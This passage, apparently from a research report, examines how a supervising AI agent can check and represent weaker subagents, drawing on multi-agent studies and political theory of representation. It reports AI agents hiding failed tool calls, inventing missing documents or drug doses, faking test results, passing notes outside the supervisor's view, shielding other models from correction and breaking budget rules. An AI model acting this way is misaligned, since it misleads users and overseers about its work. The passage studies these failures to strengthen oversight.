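Here $g$ is the goal, $R_f$ is the agent's final report and $\tau$ is the full record of what it did. $\Phi$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the condition holds when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so an agent that wrongly believed it had finished could also meet it, and its supervisor would be just as misinformed.

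There were five kinds of task:

| The agent's job | What went wrong | What counted as hiding it | Average for 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from a file | The file-reading tool was broken | Not reporting that the file would not open | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| Answer a question from a file | The file lacked the information | Giving a definite answer without mentioning this | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
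| Answer a question from a file | The file would not open, but a similar one would | Using the other file without mentioning it | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| Download a document, then do a second task | There was no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
| Download a document, then do a second task | The document did not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

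In one medical task, an agent couldn't find the dose of a drug and supplied a specific number anyway. Some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. This happened in 22.3 percent of the tasks with no download tool and 45.0 percent of those with a nonexistent document. GPT-5 also wrote such files, but it usually labelled them as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest.

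The instructions were part of the problem, because many tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left the agent little room to mention a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models that had hidden the most failures, the rates of hiding them fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent, 95.0 to 72.5 percent and 87.5 to 52.5 percent. A supervisor that requires a strict format from a subagent should therefore include a field for reporting problems.

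Dropping the second task from the download jobs reduced unreported failures by 2.5 to 20 points but did not reduce the share of invented files. Removing hints about the document's contents made little difference.

Telling the agents not to guess or simulate, and to report anything unusual, cut the rates for the same three models from 63.8 to 25.0 percent, from 83.3 to 50.0 percent, and from 77.5 to 30.0 percent. The paper describes this as a test on the first two kinds of task, but the starting figures match averages that include the third. The brief for the payment test contains a similar instruction. Such an instruction is well worth including, but a supervisor that relied on it alone would still miss many failures.

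#### What carries over to an AI supervisor

In this study, the agent works for a human user, who sees only the final report. A supervising agent that reads only its subagent's summary is in much the same position, so it has little reason to expect more honest reports. However, the study did not test whether agents report differently to another agent.

The study also doesn't show that weaker agents hide more. Qwen3-32B, one of the smaller models, concealed the broken file reader in 70 percent of cases, as often as Claude Sonnet 4. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained specifically to deceive less, had low rates on the nonexistent documents, which suggests that training can help.

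A supervisor can often look at the work, which gives it a large advantage over the user in the study. But it usually has to find out for itself what went wrong, whereas the model that graded the reports knew what was in each file and what to look for.

### Reading the report or rerunning the test

The value of a report depends on how often a subagent that has failed would send the same report. If $s$ is the chance that the subagent really fixed the test and $r$ is the chance that it reports success after failing, and it always reports a real success, then

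$$P(\text{fixed} \mid \text{reported fixed}) = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,r}$$

Take a subagent that succeeds 70 percent of the time, and borrow the 62.5 percent from the tasks with a broken file reader as a rough value for $r$:

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.625} \approx 0.79$$

The report raises the supervisor's confidence only from 70 to 79 percent. If the supervisor reruns the test instead, $r$ becomes the chance that a bad repair passes. If we give that chance an invented value of 5 percent, a pass raises the supervisor's confidence to about 98 percent.

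The difference is larger for weaker subagents. If a subagent succeeds only 30 percent of the time, the supervisor can be 41 percent sure of success when the subagent reports it and 90 percent sure when a test passes. These figures are only illustrative, because Guo and colleagues gave their agents jobs they could not complete honestly, and a subagent may behave differently when the job is merely hard.

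The supervisor should get a test's output directly from the software that ran the test, or from its own run. Output that the subagent includes in its report is weaker evidence, because an agent that can invent a medical record can also invent a line saying that every test passed.

A rerun can also mislead, because the test will pass every time if the subagent deleted the failing check or wrote the expected answer into the code. The supervisor should therefore run its own copy of the original test and read the changes to the payment code. Both steps are quick for a small repair.

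Many jobs have no test to rerun. If a subagent has summarised 30 documents, the supervisor could check three of them against what the subagent wrote. In Ao and colleagues' scheduling experiment, reviewers caught the planner's mistakes only when they could open the original records.

### Sending work back, reassigning it or stopping it

If the rerun fails, the supervisor should send back the exact error and say what to change. Liu's subagents did best when they could use their own judgement on the first attempt but had to follow exact corrections afterwards. If the supervisor said only "It still doesn't work", a weak subagent would have to repeat the diagnosis it already got wrong.

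When an agent fails a second time in the same way, the supervisor has good reason to reassign the job. LivingArena found that models tend to keep failing in subjects where they have failed before, so another copy of the same model may do no better. The supervisor could choose a different model or fix the work itself.

The supervisor should stop a subagent that tries to get around a denied permission or edits files it was told to leave alone. Stopping it doesn't undo what it has already done, so the supervisor still has to compare the files with an earlier copy, restore what the subagent changed, and tell the user about anything it can't undo, such as a payment already sent.

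After a false report, the supervisor should also recheck work it has already accepted from that subagent. If the subagent claimed to have run a test that it never ran, its earlier reports of passing tests are much less reliable too.

### What central supervision does to errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the other agents and checks their work before combining it. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a third kind of team, peers debate each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some contact between peers.

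The best-known result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' records, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave.

For wrong answers, Kim and colleagues use a simpler ratio:

$$A = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

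where $P$ is the share of tasks solved. They put this between about 1.1 and 1.3. Their average success rates are 46.6 percent for single agents, 37.0 for independent teams and 46.3 for centralised ones, which gives

$$\frac{0.630}{0.534} \approx 1.18 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.537}{0.534} \approx 1.01$$

So independent teams failed about 18 percent more often than a single agent, while centralised teams failed about as often as a single agent. Supervision removed the harm of splitting up the work but brought no overall gain over a single agent. When the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the 17.2 and 4.4 figures had no significant effect of their own on performance.

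The breakdown by type of error is more encouraging for supervisors:

| Type of error | Baseline | Independent team | Centralised team | Debating peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Failing to coordinate | None | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

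Supervision helped most with forgotten information, perhaps because the orchestrator sees several agents' results together. Agents that debated as peers got much of the same benefit and solved slightly more tasks overall (47.7 percent), so checking may matter more than having a supervisor.

The effect of centralisation depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could research news, company filings and operations separately, centralised teams solved 63.1 percent of the tasks and single agents solved 34.9 percent. In a planning test based on Minecraft, centralised teams succeeded 28.2 percent of the time and single agents 56.8 percent. A single agent could craft a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Every team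 had the same total budget, so communication between agents used up resources they needed for the work.

#### Strong supervisors with weak subagents

Most of these teams used one model in every role, so the results above are weak evidence of how well a stronger agent checks weaker ones. A smaller experiment on difficult web searches combined strong and weak models from the same company, and repeated this for three companies. In all three cases, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did better than a strong orchestrator with weak subagents. With Anthropic's models, the weak orchestrator with strong subagents even beat an all-strong team, by 42 to 32 percent.

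On the same searches, a wider set of mixed centralised teams scored an average of 12.6 points below teams using only the strong model. In Liu's bug repairs, by contrast, GPT-5-mini directed by Sonnet did about as well as Sonnet alone. The kind of work may explain the difference. A supervisor can find a fault in a repair by reading it, but it can't easily tell from a search report that the subagent missed the page that mattered.

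#### A simple model of checking

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) provides a model of why checking helps at all. Suppose that $n$ agents each do a separate part of a job, each gets its part wrong with probability $p$, and one surviving error spoils the whole. If a supervisor catches a share $d$ of the errors, the job fails with probability

$$1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

If four agents are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the job fails 34 percent of the time without a check. If the supervisor catches three quarters of the errors, the failure rate drops to 9.6 percent, about the same as for one agent doing one part.

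The paper cites the 17.2 and 4.4 figures beside this model, but they don't confirm it. In the model, a team of $n$ agents can fail at most $n$ times as often as one agent. The teams in Kim and colleagues' main experiments had no more than four agents, so the factor of 17.2 must measure something else. The model also assumes that the supervisor catches every kind of error at the same rate, which is unlikely if the supervisor shares some of its subagents' mistaken beliefs.

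### Where checking breaks down

A supervisor can only catch errors if it checks for the right things. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 types, in a classification called MAST. Human experts developed it by studying 150 records of agents at work, and a language model then used it to label 1,642 records from seven systems.

The 14 failure types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work. The last group accounted for 23.5 percent of the failures. Some systems had an agent dedicated to verification, but its checks were superficial, like confirming that payment code runs without checking whether it charges the right amount. In one test, adding a check against the task's overall goal improved success by 15.6 percent.

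Most of the failures therefore began before the final check, so a better checker would not have prevented them. These systems typically ran on a single model from the GPT-4o generation, so the percentages may not hold for current products or for teams that mix stronger and weaker models.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) supports the general pattern with a forecasting case. Agents later in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence, which the paper classifies as a verification failure under MAST.

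*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) revises the MAST list of failure types for agents that work for different principals and keep private information. MAST was based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of its failure types, such as losing the conversation history or repeating a step, don't arise when each agent has its own context. Others become more serious, and new ones appear. Subagents in products such as Claude Code fall between the two cases because they have separate contexts but usually share a supervisor and files.

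### When the supervisor is wrong

Putting one agent in charge also means that its mistakes reach every subagent. Imagine that ten subagents need to know where the payment settings are, and that any agent working this out has a 5 percent chance of getting it wrong. If each subagent works it out independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

Suppose a supervisor has a 5 percent chance of answering a question wrongly and puts its answer in the briefs of ten subagents. The chance that all ten are wrong is then 5 percent. If each subagent worked out the answer independently with the same error rate, the average number of mistaken subagents would be the same, but some would almost certainly be right and could contradict the others. When the subagents all rely on the supervisor's wrong answer, the supervisor receives ten consistent reports that look like strong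 confirmation of its mistake.

The Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* defines a cascading reliability failure as the spread and reinforcement of one agent's errors across a network. It warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Kim and colleagues describe the orchestrator in a centralised team as a bottleneck.

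One precaution is to let a subagent check the supervisor's assumptions before acting on them. For example, the payment brief describes the moved folder as a likely but unconfirmed cause. Another is to give one subagent the original request instead of the supervisor's version and compare its answer with those of the other subagents.

#### Shared blind spots

A check also loses value when the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it is checking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The basic formula is

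$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Their full measure also takes into account which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

Consider two models that each answer 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent. If they actually agree on 91 percent, then

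$$\kappa = \frac{0.91 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.5$$

and both are wrong on 5.5 percent of the questions. A supervisor that checked the other model's answers against its own would miss 10 percent of the mistakes in the first case and 55 percent in the second, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others on difficult exam questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, but after they controlled for it, the correlation for each judge was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

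They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. This trend is among models of similar strength, so it doesn't show that a strong supervisor shares most of its errors with much weaker subagents. A large gap in capability might help, since the weaker model will make many mistakes that the stronger one wouldn't. The risk of shared mistakes is greatest when the supervisor and subagents run on the same model, as they do in OpenAI's Responses API beta.

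The results are correlations from multiple-choice tests, so they don't prove that similarity causes the favourable judgements. They still give developers another reason to rerun the payment test rather than ask for a second opinion. The test's result doesn't depend on what the two models believe, unless one of them wrote the test based on a misunderstanding they share.

#### Messages that bypass the supervisor

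A supervisor can also miss what agents do together when the agents communicate outside the channels it can see. For example, subagents that share a filesystem could leave each other notes in a file the supervisor never opens. If one subagent wrote down a guess about the payment settings and another relied on it, the supervisor would get two matching reports without knowing that both came from the same guess.

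A supervisor that only reads reports would not see an exchange like that. Developers need software that restricts and records the connections between agents, and the supervisor or a person must review those records. In some experiments, models have also shielded other models from correction, which is a reason not to rely on a single model's account of the agents below it.

### Who checks the supervisor

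A sceptic could object that a strong supervisor only shifts the problem of trust from the subagents to the supervisor. The user adds a supervisor because checking every subagent would take too long or require too much skill, and then depends on the supervisor's report. If the user couldn't judge the subagents' work, they may find it no easier to judge the supervisor's verdict on that work, and a more capable supervisor can make mistakes that are harder to spot.

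Guo and colleagues' results apply directly to this last step, because the user in their study sees only an agent's final report. A supervisor could check its subagents carefully and still hide that it never managed to run the test.

The objection is weaker for some jobs than for others. The user can run the payment test in a minute, whoever made the repair. A supervisor also reduces the number of agents the user has to check. If the user rechecks 20 accepted jobs chosen at random, and the supervisor should have rejected 10 percent of what it accepted, the chance of finding at least one bad job is

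$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

This works only if the user can recognise bad work. The user may have no equivalent of the payment test for a long research report or a strategic recommendation, so the objection is stronger in those cases.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the related point that accidents in a system can come from how its parts interact, even when each part works as designed. Checking each agent therefore can't replace checking the combined result. The findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. In the payment example, the user should see the results of the supervisor's checks and be able to reverse the repair.

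*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, partly answers the objection. It discusses people handing over AI safety research and strategic decisions to AI systems, which is a much larger undertaking than a coding job. It argues that the safest way to do this is to defer to systems only "a bit above" the minimum capability the work requires.

Redwood Research argues that less capable systems are less likely to scheme (secretly work against the people relying on them). They are also easier to oversee on a given task and would find it harder to gain power if something went wrong. A group could defer to AI systems on some tasks while keeping strict control over others.

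For a layered product, this would mean choosing the least capable supervisor that checks its subagents reliably, rather than the strongest one. The user would give up some performance, but the supervisor's mistakes would be easier to find.

That minimum is hard to find. Redwood Research isn't sure which abilities its own, much larger handover would require, and expects the tradeoffs to be hard to estimate. Choosing too weak a supervisor is also a problem, since more capable overseers tended to do better in Engels and colleagues' games, and adding a verifier to Jiang and colleagues' teams seemed to help only when the verifier was the better planner. A developer could look for the minimum by planting known faults in subagents' work, such as a deleted test or an invented result, and counting how many each candidate supervisor catches.

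## Whether a stronger agent can represent a weaker one faithfully

A supervisor that catches every fault in its subagents' work could still be bad at presenting their requests to the user. It checks the work on the user's behalf, but representing a subagent would mean acting on the subagent's behalf, which it may have no instruction or reason to do.

### What representation requires

Most of the theory of representation concerns politicians and voters, but much of it applies to anyone who speaks for someone else. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin defined representing as making someone "present again". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she separated acting for others from the formal arrangements around it. Those arrangements are authorisation, which is how a representative gets the position, and accountability,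 which lets the people represented punish a representative who ignores their wishes. An elected politician has both, because voters choose her and can vote her out.

The payment subagent has no such power over its supervisor. The user or developer put the supervisor in charge, and the subagent can't replace it. The subagent may never learn what the supervisor told the user, so it can't object to a bad summary either.

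The supervisor may end up speaking for the subagent anyway. The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that an audience can turn someone into an informal representative by treating them as speaking for a group, even if nobody chose them. A user does this when they read the supervisor's summary as the subagent's view. If the summary is wrong, the user may refuse a request that the subagent never made.

### Delegates and trustees

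A delegate follows the stated wishes of the people it represents, while a trustee does what it judges best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgement as well as his hard work.

When the payment subagent sends "I need admin access", a delegate asks the user for admin access. A trustee might work out that the subagent needs only the test server's address and ask for that instead. Of the four ways to handle the request, quoting it is closest to acting as a delegate, and inferring the need is closest to acting as a trustee.

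But a supervisor that uses its own judgement is not necessarily the subagent's trustee. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld distinguishes between whose good a representative pursues and whose judgement it relies on. If the supervisor drops the request because admin access would put the user's accounts at risk, it is using its own judgement for the user's good. It may be making the right decision, but it is not representing the subagent.

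Pitkin imagines attending a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones would probably make the wrong decision, but his representative has no duty to make the same one. By this reasoning, a stronger supervisor can represent a weaker subagent without repeating its mistakes.

Pitkin takes a position between the two. She argues that the representative should act in the represented person's interest while responding to their wishes, so that they don't object to what it does in their name. A message that quotes "I need admin access" and then suggests that one address would be enough comes fairly close to this.

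#### What happens when models act as trustees

Trustees can mistake their own opinions for their clients' interests. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), Fulay, Zhu and colleagues looked for this mistake in four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, then had each model vote on proposals on the voters' behalf. Some proposals were about contested issues such as immigration, and others were about issues on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination.

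As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each result would be for the voter, on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the estimates for "yes" and for "no", and chose the larger total:

$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the estimate for period $t$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later periods count. Suppose that "yes" scores 30 in the first period and 70 in each of the other five, while "no" always scores 50. If only the first period counts, "no" wins by 50 to 30. If all six count equally, "yes" wins by 380 to 300. (The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term estimate.)

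They compared these votes with each model's default, meaning how it voted when it had no voter to represent. On contested proposals, trustees that gave the long term a heavy weight moved towards their own defaults:

| Model | Delegate votes that match the model's default | Trustee votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
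| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59 to 92 percent.

Fulay and colleagues see a benefit on the other proposals, where trustees moved towards the expert view. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 to nearly 100 percent. But the models' default views already matched the experts' on all of these proposals, so the trustees may again have been voting for their own opinions.

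The voters were imaginary humans, and even the delegates had to guess their wishes, whereas a subagent can say what it wants. The experiment still gives a reason to be careful with trustees, because a supervisor that reports what its subagent "really needs" may be describing what it would want in the subagent's place. The drift was also clearer in the larger models, so a stronger supervisor may not be safer in this respect.

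### Why passing on a request may be only reporting

Political theorists often call the person represented the "principal". In a layered product, the supervisor's principal is the user. If the supervisor also represented the subagent, it would be working for both the user who makes a request and the subagent that carries it out.

Current rules settle this in the user's favour. Under Claude's constitution, for instance, a supervisor should treat a subagent's output as information, so it has no duty to advance the subagent's request. If the supervisor thinks the user would rather not hear about the locked file, it can drop the matter and still be doing its job. A lawyer, by contrast, would be failing at her job if she dropped a client's claim to spare the other side some trouble.

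The political theorist Thomas Fossen distinguishes acting for someone from portraying them in a certain way, as a picture does. A journalist who accurately quotes a striking worker portrays the worker's demand but doesn't act for the worker. Similarly, a supervisor that tells the user "the subagent has asked for admin access" is usually only reporting the request. A supervisor can therefore relay a subagent's words exactly without representing the subagent.

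Reporting is often enough, since the user and the subagent both need the payment test to pass. Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, argues that representatives need less monitoring when they already have their own reasons to do what the people they represent want. But when the subagent's task conflicts with something else the user cares about, such as the cost of the job or the safety of a password, the supervisor has a reason to play the request down, and the user can't tell from the summary whether it has.

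#### A separate advocate

One remedy is to give the request to a different agent, whose only job is to make the best honest case for it. The supervisor or the user would then decide. Courts do something similar for children by appointing a guardian *ad litem*, who looks after the child's side of a case. According to the D.C. Bar, a guardian in Washington acts as the child's lawyer unless there is a conflict, but also monitors the child's well-being and reports to the court. Even a dedicated advocate can therefore have conflicting duties.

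It can also be unclear who instructs the advocate. *Conflicts of Interest in the Representation of Children* points out that a child's lawyer may have no clear person to ask for decisions on the child's behalf. An advocate for a weak subagent would have the same difficulty if the subagent couldn't explain what it needed. If the advocate asked the supervisor instead, the user would again be hearing the supervisor's version.

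An advocate also takes extra resources, and a persuasive one could get the subagent access it doesn't need. Using an advocate would make the most sense for rare, important requests that the supervisor has a reason to refuse.

#### The subagent's own words

Attaching the subagent's message to the supervisor's summary takes far fewer resources. The software should do this automatically, because a supervisor that chooses when to attach the message can also leave it out. The user would see "I need admin access" and the error log beneath whatever the supervisor wrote about them.

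As with any quoted request, the user would also get the subagent's mistakes, and the software should label the message as carrying no authority.

#### A way to contest the summary

The software could also show the subagent the summary and let it add a short correction. Suppose the supervisor writes that the subagent needs only the test server's address. The subagent might reply:

> I also need to change the timeout in that file. The address alone will not fix the test.

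The user would then know that sending the address won't finish the job. This resembles what Mansbridge calls deliberative accountability, in which both sides ask questions and explain themselves, and it doesn't require the power to punish the supervisor. A limit of one correction would stop the two agents from arguing indefinitely.

A subagent's agreement would still be weak evidence that the summary is fair. The subagent may not be capable enough to notice a mistake, and its supervisor wrote the brief that shaped its request. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* describes the same problem in politics, where what voters want can't serve as an independent test of politicians who shape those wants. A subagent instructed in its brief to ask for as little as possible will probably approve a summary in which it asks for very little.

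### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave AI representatives a much clearer duty to their clients. In this December 2025 experiment, 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

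Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants didn't know how the runs differed or which one would count until they had finished a survey about the results. The run that counted used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

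Opus was the better representative by most objective measures. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the choice of model had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05:

| Measure | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
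| Price when each model sold the same item | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price as a seller, all four runs | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price as a buyer, all four runs | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Client's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

These amounts are large for a market in which the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer and seller traded the same broken bicycle for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates could be somewhat too high because agents chose whom to trade with. Opus may have found better opportunities and also bargained harder.

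Clients mostly failed to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The sample is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus, but the split shows that many clients couldn't reliably tell when they had the weaker representative.

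Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't help much either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the effect was no longer significant.

#### What this means for AI clients

The clients in Project Deal were human, and Anthropic compared each representative with the agents it negotiated against, not with its client, so the results don't show that a strong agent represents a weaker agent well. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company, and the market was fairly friendly.

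A subagent would probably find it even harder to notice poor representation. The employees could compare results from four markets, but a subagent usually sees one outcome, if any. It may learn that the user refused its request but not how the supervisor presented it.

Opus did well by getting more money from the other side, but that measure of success is harder to apply when a supervisor takes a subagent's request to the user, because the supervisor works for the user. Describing the request accurately matters more than getting it approved, and a supervisor that talked the user into granting unnecessary admin access would be doing a bad job.

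### Negotiation between unequal agents

More controlled experiments also find that weak representatives cost their clients money. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over the prices of electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget. They paired DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, with three weaker models, and compared the prices with those when R1 negotiated with itself:

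| Weaker model | Price when it buys from R1 | Price when it sells to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% higher | 14% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% higher | 8% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% higher | 7% lower |

The figures in the last column are for prices, though Zhu and colleagues describe them as lost earnings. The percentage loss of profit would be larger. If a product cost the seller $80 and normally sold for $100, a 14 percent lower price would cut the profit from $20 to $6. The comparison covers only 39 sets of negotiations that all the pairings completed. The average price was about $1.4 million, so houses must account for most of it.

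Some representatives also broke their clients' rules, and stronger negotiators did not always follow them more reliably. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B accepted deals above its budget in 11.8 percent of cases, while R1 did so in 1.7 percent. But o3, the strongest negotiator overall, went over budget in 2.7 percent of cases, compared with only 0.4 percent for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

Buyers often told the seller their budget too, although their instructions said to reveal it only if necessary. Some of those with generous budgets then paid more than the list price. A supervisor could make a similar mistake by sharing more of a subagent's context than a request requires, especially with another company's agent.

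#### When the stronger model is the worse choice

A stronger model is not always the better representative. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew something about future demand had to agree on a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't.

The stronger models made far fewer serious mistakes. The weakest of three tiers accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and none for the strongest. The stronger models also created more value for the two sides to share.

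The model's developer was a better predictor of who got that value. When models from the same company negotiated with each other, the buyer's share averaged 40 percent for OpenAI, 50 percent for Google and 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27 percent when it sold to the other companies' strongest models, so a seller who chose it for its general ability would have had the worst representative of the three.

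Instructions also mattered more here than in Project Deal. The researchers told both agents how patient each side was, or how much a delay would reduce the value of a deal. These settings accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the design could explain. The two experiments may disagree because patience changes what an agent can gain by waiting, whereas an instruction to "negotiate hard" may change little except the agent's tone.

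Understanding the other side doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents responded to what the other side valued but didn't consistently use this knowledge to get better terms. A supervisor might likewise know what would reassure the user about sharing a file and still leave it out of the message.

### Hierarchical agency

In all of these experiments, the client's wishes came from outside the system, as an interview or a budget. A subagent is part of the same system as its supervisor, so it is less clear what counts as the subagent's side of a request. Jan Kulveit, a founder of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group who studies systems of humans and AIs, thinks nobody has a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*).

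In *Hierarchical Agency*, a 2024 dialogue with Claude, Kulveit calls an agent made up of other agents a "superagent" and its parts "subagents", as with a company and its departments. He counts a group as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and goals helps predict its behaviour. In the payment example, the superagent would be the whole team, and the supervisor would be one of its subagents.

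Kulveit wants a theory that meets three conditions:

- It should describe the whole and the parts with the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would fail, because a contract isn't an agent.
- It should cover real situations, such as conflicts between layers, or a superagent that gains agency at its subagents' expense.
- Its objects should represent intentions, including goals and beliefs.

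He hopes for something like game theory, which gave people precise ways to discuss conflict and cooperation they had previously understood only informally. Ideally, the theory could define what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. It might also identify when a team treats one of its agents unfairly, which would give "faithful representation" a more exact meaning.

#### Objections and a small model

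One commenter asked if the main issue is simply whether the agents at the top have the right goals. Kulveit answered that a superagent need not be more powerful than its parts. For example, a university's tea appreciation society has some agency as a group, but not much compared with its members.

The same commenter doubted that a human mind works like a group of agents, and expected the parts of early general AI systems not to behave like agents either. This objection is weaker for layered products, because their parts are separately running models with their own contexts and tools. Another commenter warned that large systems can follow different rules from their parts, as in physics, so a single theory for every level may be impossible.

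One commenter replying to Kulveit preferred the name "coalitional" to "hierarchical", because coalitions often consist of smaller coalitions, while a hierarchy could have three layers that do three completely different things. Current products look more like that kind of hierarchy, because the supervisor and its subagents do different jobs.

A reviewer of the dialogue sketched a simple mathematical model of when a group has intentions. Let $f(d, w)$ be the outcome when an agent makes decision $d$ in world $w$. The agent's actual decision $d^*$ shows intent if some belief $b$ about the world and some utility function $u$ would make it the single best choice:

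$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\,[u(f(d^*, w))] > \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\,[u(f(d, w))] \quad \text{for every } d \neq d^*$$

Each side of the formula is the average value that the agent would expect from a decision.

Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. If each believes that the other would anticipate a fixed choice, flipping may be its single best option, so each shows intent. But an agent that controlled both coins could always do at least as well by fixing the best pair of results. Flipping therefore can't be its single best option, so the pair shows no intent as a group. If both agents make fixed choices instead, the pair can show intent too.

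The reviewer calls the model extremely simplistic, and it is far from a theory of kindness. But it shows that a group of agents can lack a shared goal even when each agent acts sensibly. A request on behalf of "the team" may then express only the goal of the agent that wrote it.

### Whether a subagent has interests or only task requirements

The payment subagent needs the test server's address to finish its repair, as a plumber needs a wrench. If the user cancels the job, the plumber still has interests, such as getting paid, but it is less clear that the subagent still has any.

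Kulveit's view is more favourable to subagents. He describes parts of a mind as having desires that the whole can suppress or treat cooperatively, and prefers arrangements in which the parts "trust the whole". He is mainly discussing minds, and doesn't claim that a coding subagent can suffer when its supervisor ignores it. But if subagents are like parts of a mind in this respect, a subagent could have an interest in how its supervisor treats it, beyond finishing the task.

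His critic argues that the parts of an AI system will have different abilities and tendencies, but that neither makes them agents. On this view, "the subagent wants the file" is a convenient way to say that the task requires the file.

Asking the subagent what it wants is unlikely to settle the matter. In Project Deal, one employee told her agent that it could buy itself a gift, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The agent chose the gift, but it was looking for one only because she had told it to. Another agent claimed to have just moved into a new home. Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a human online, and an agent could make up a preference in the same way.

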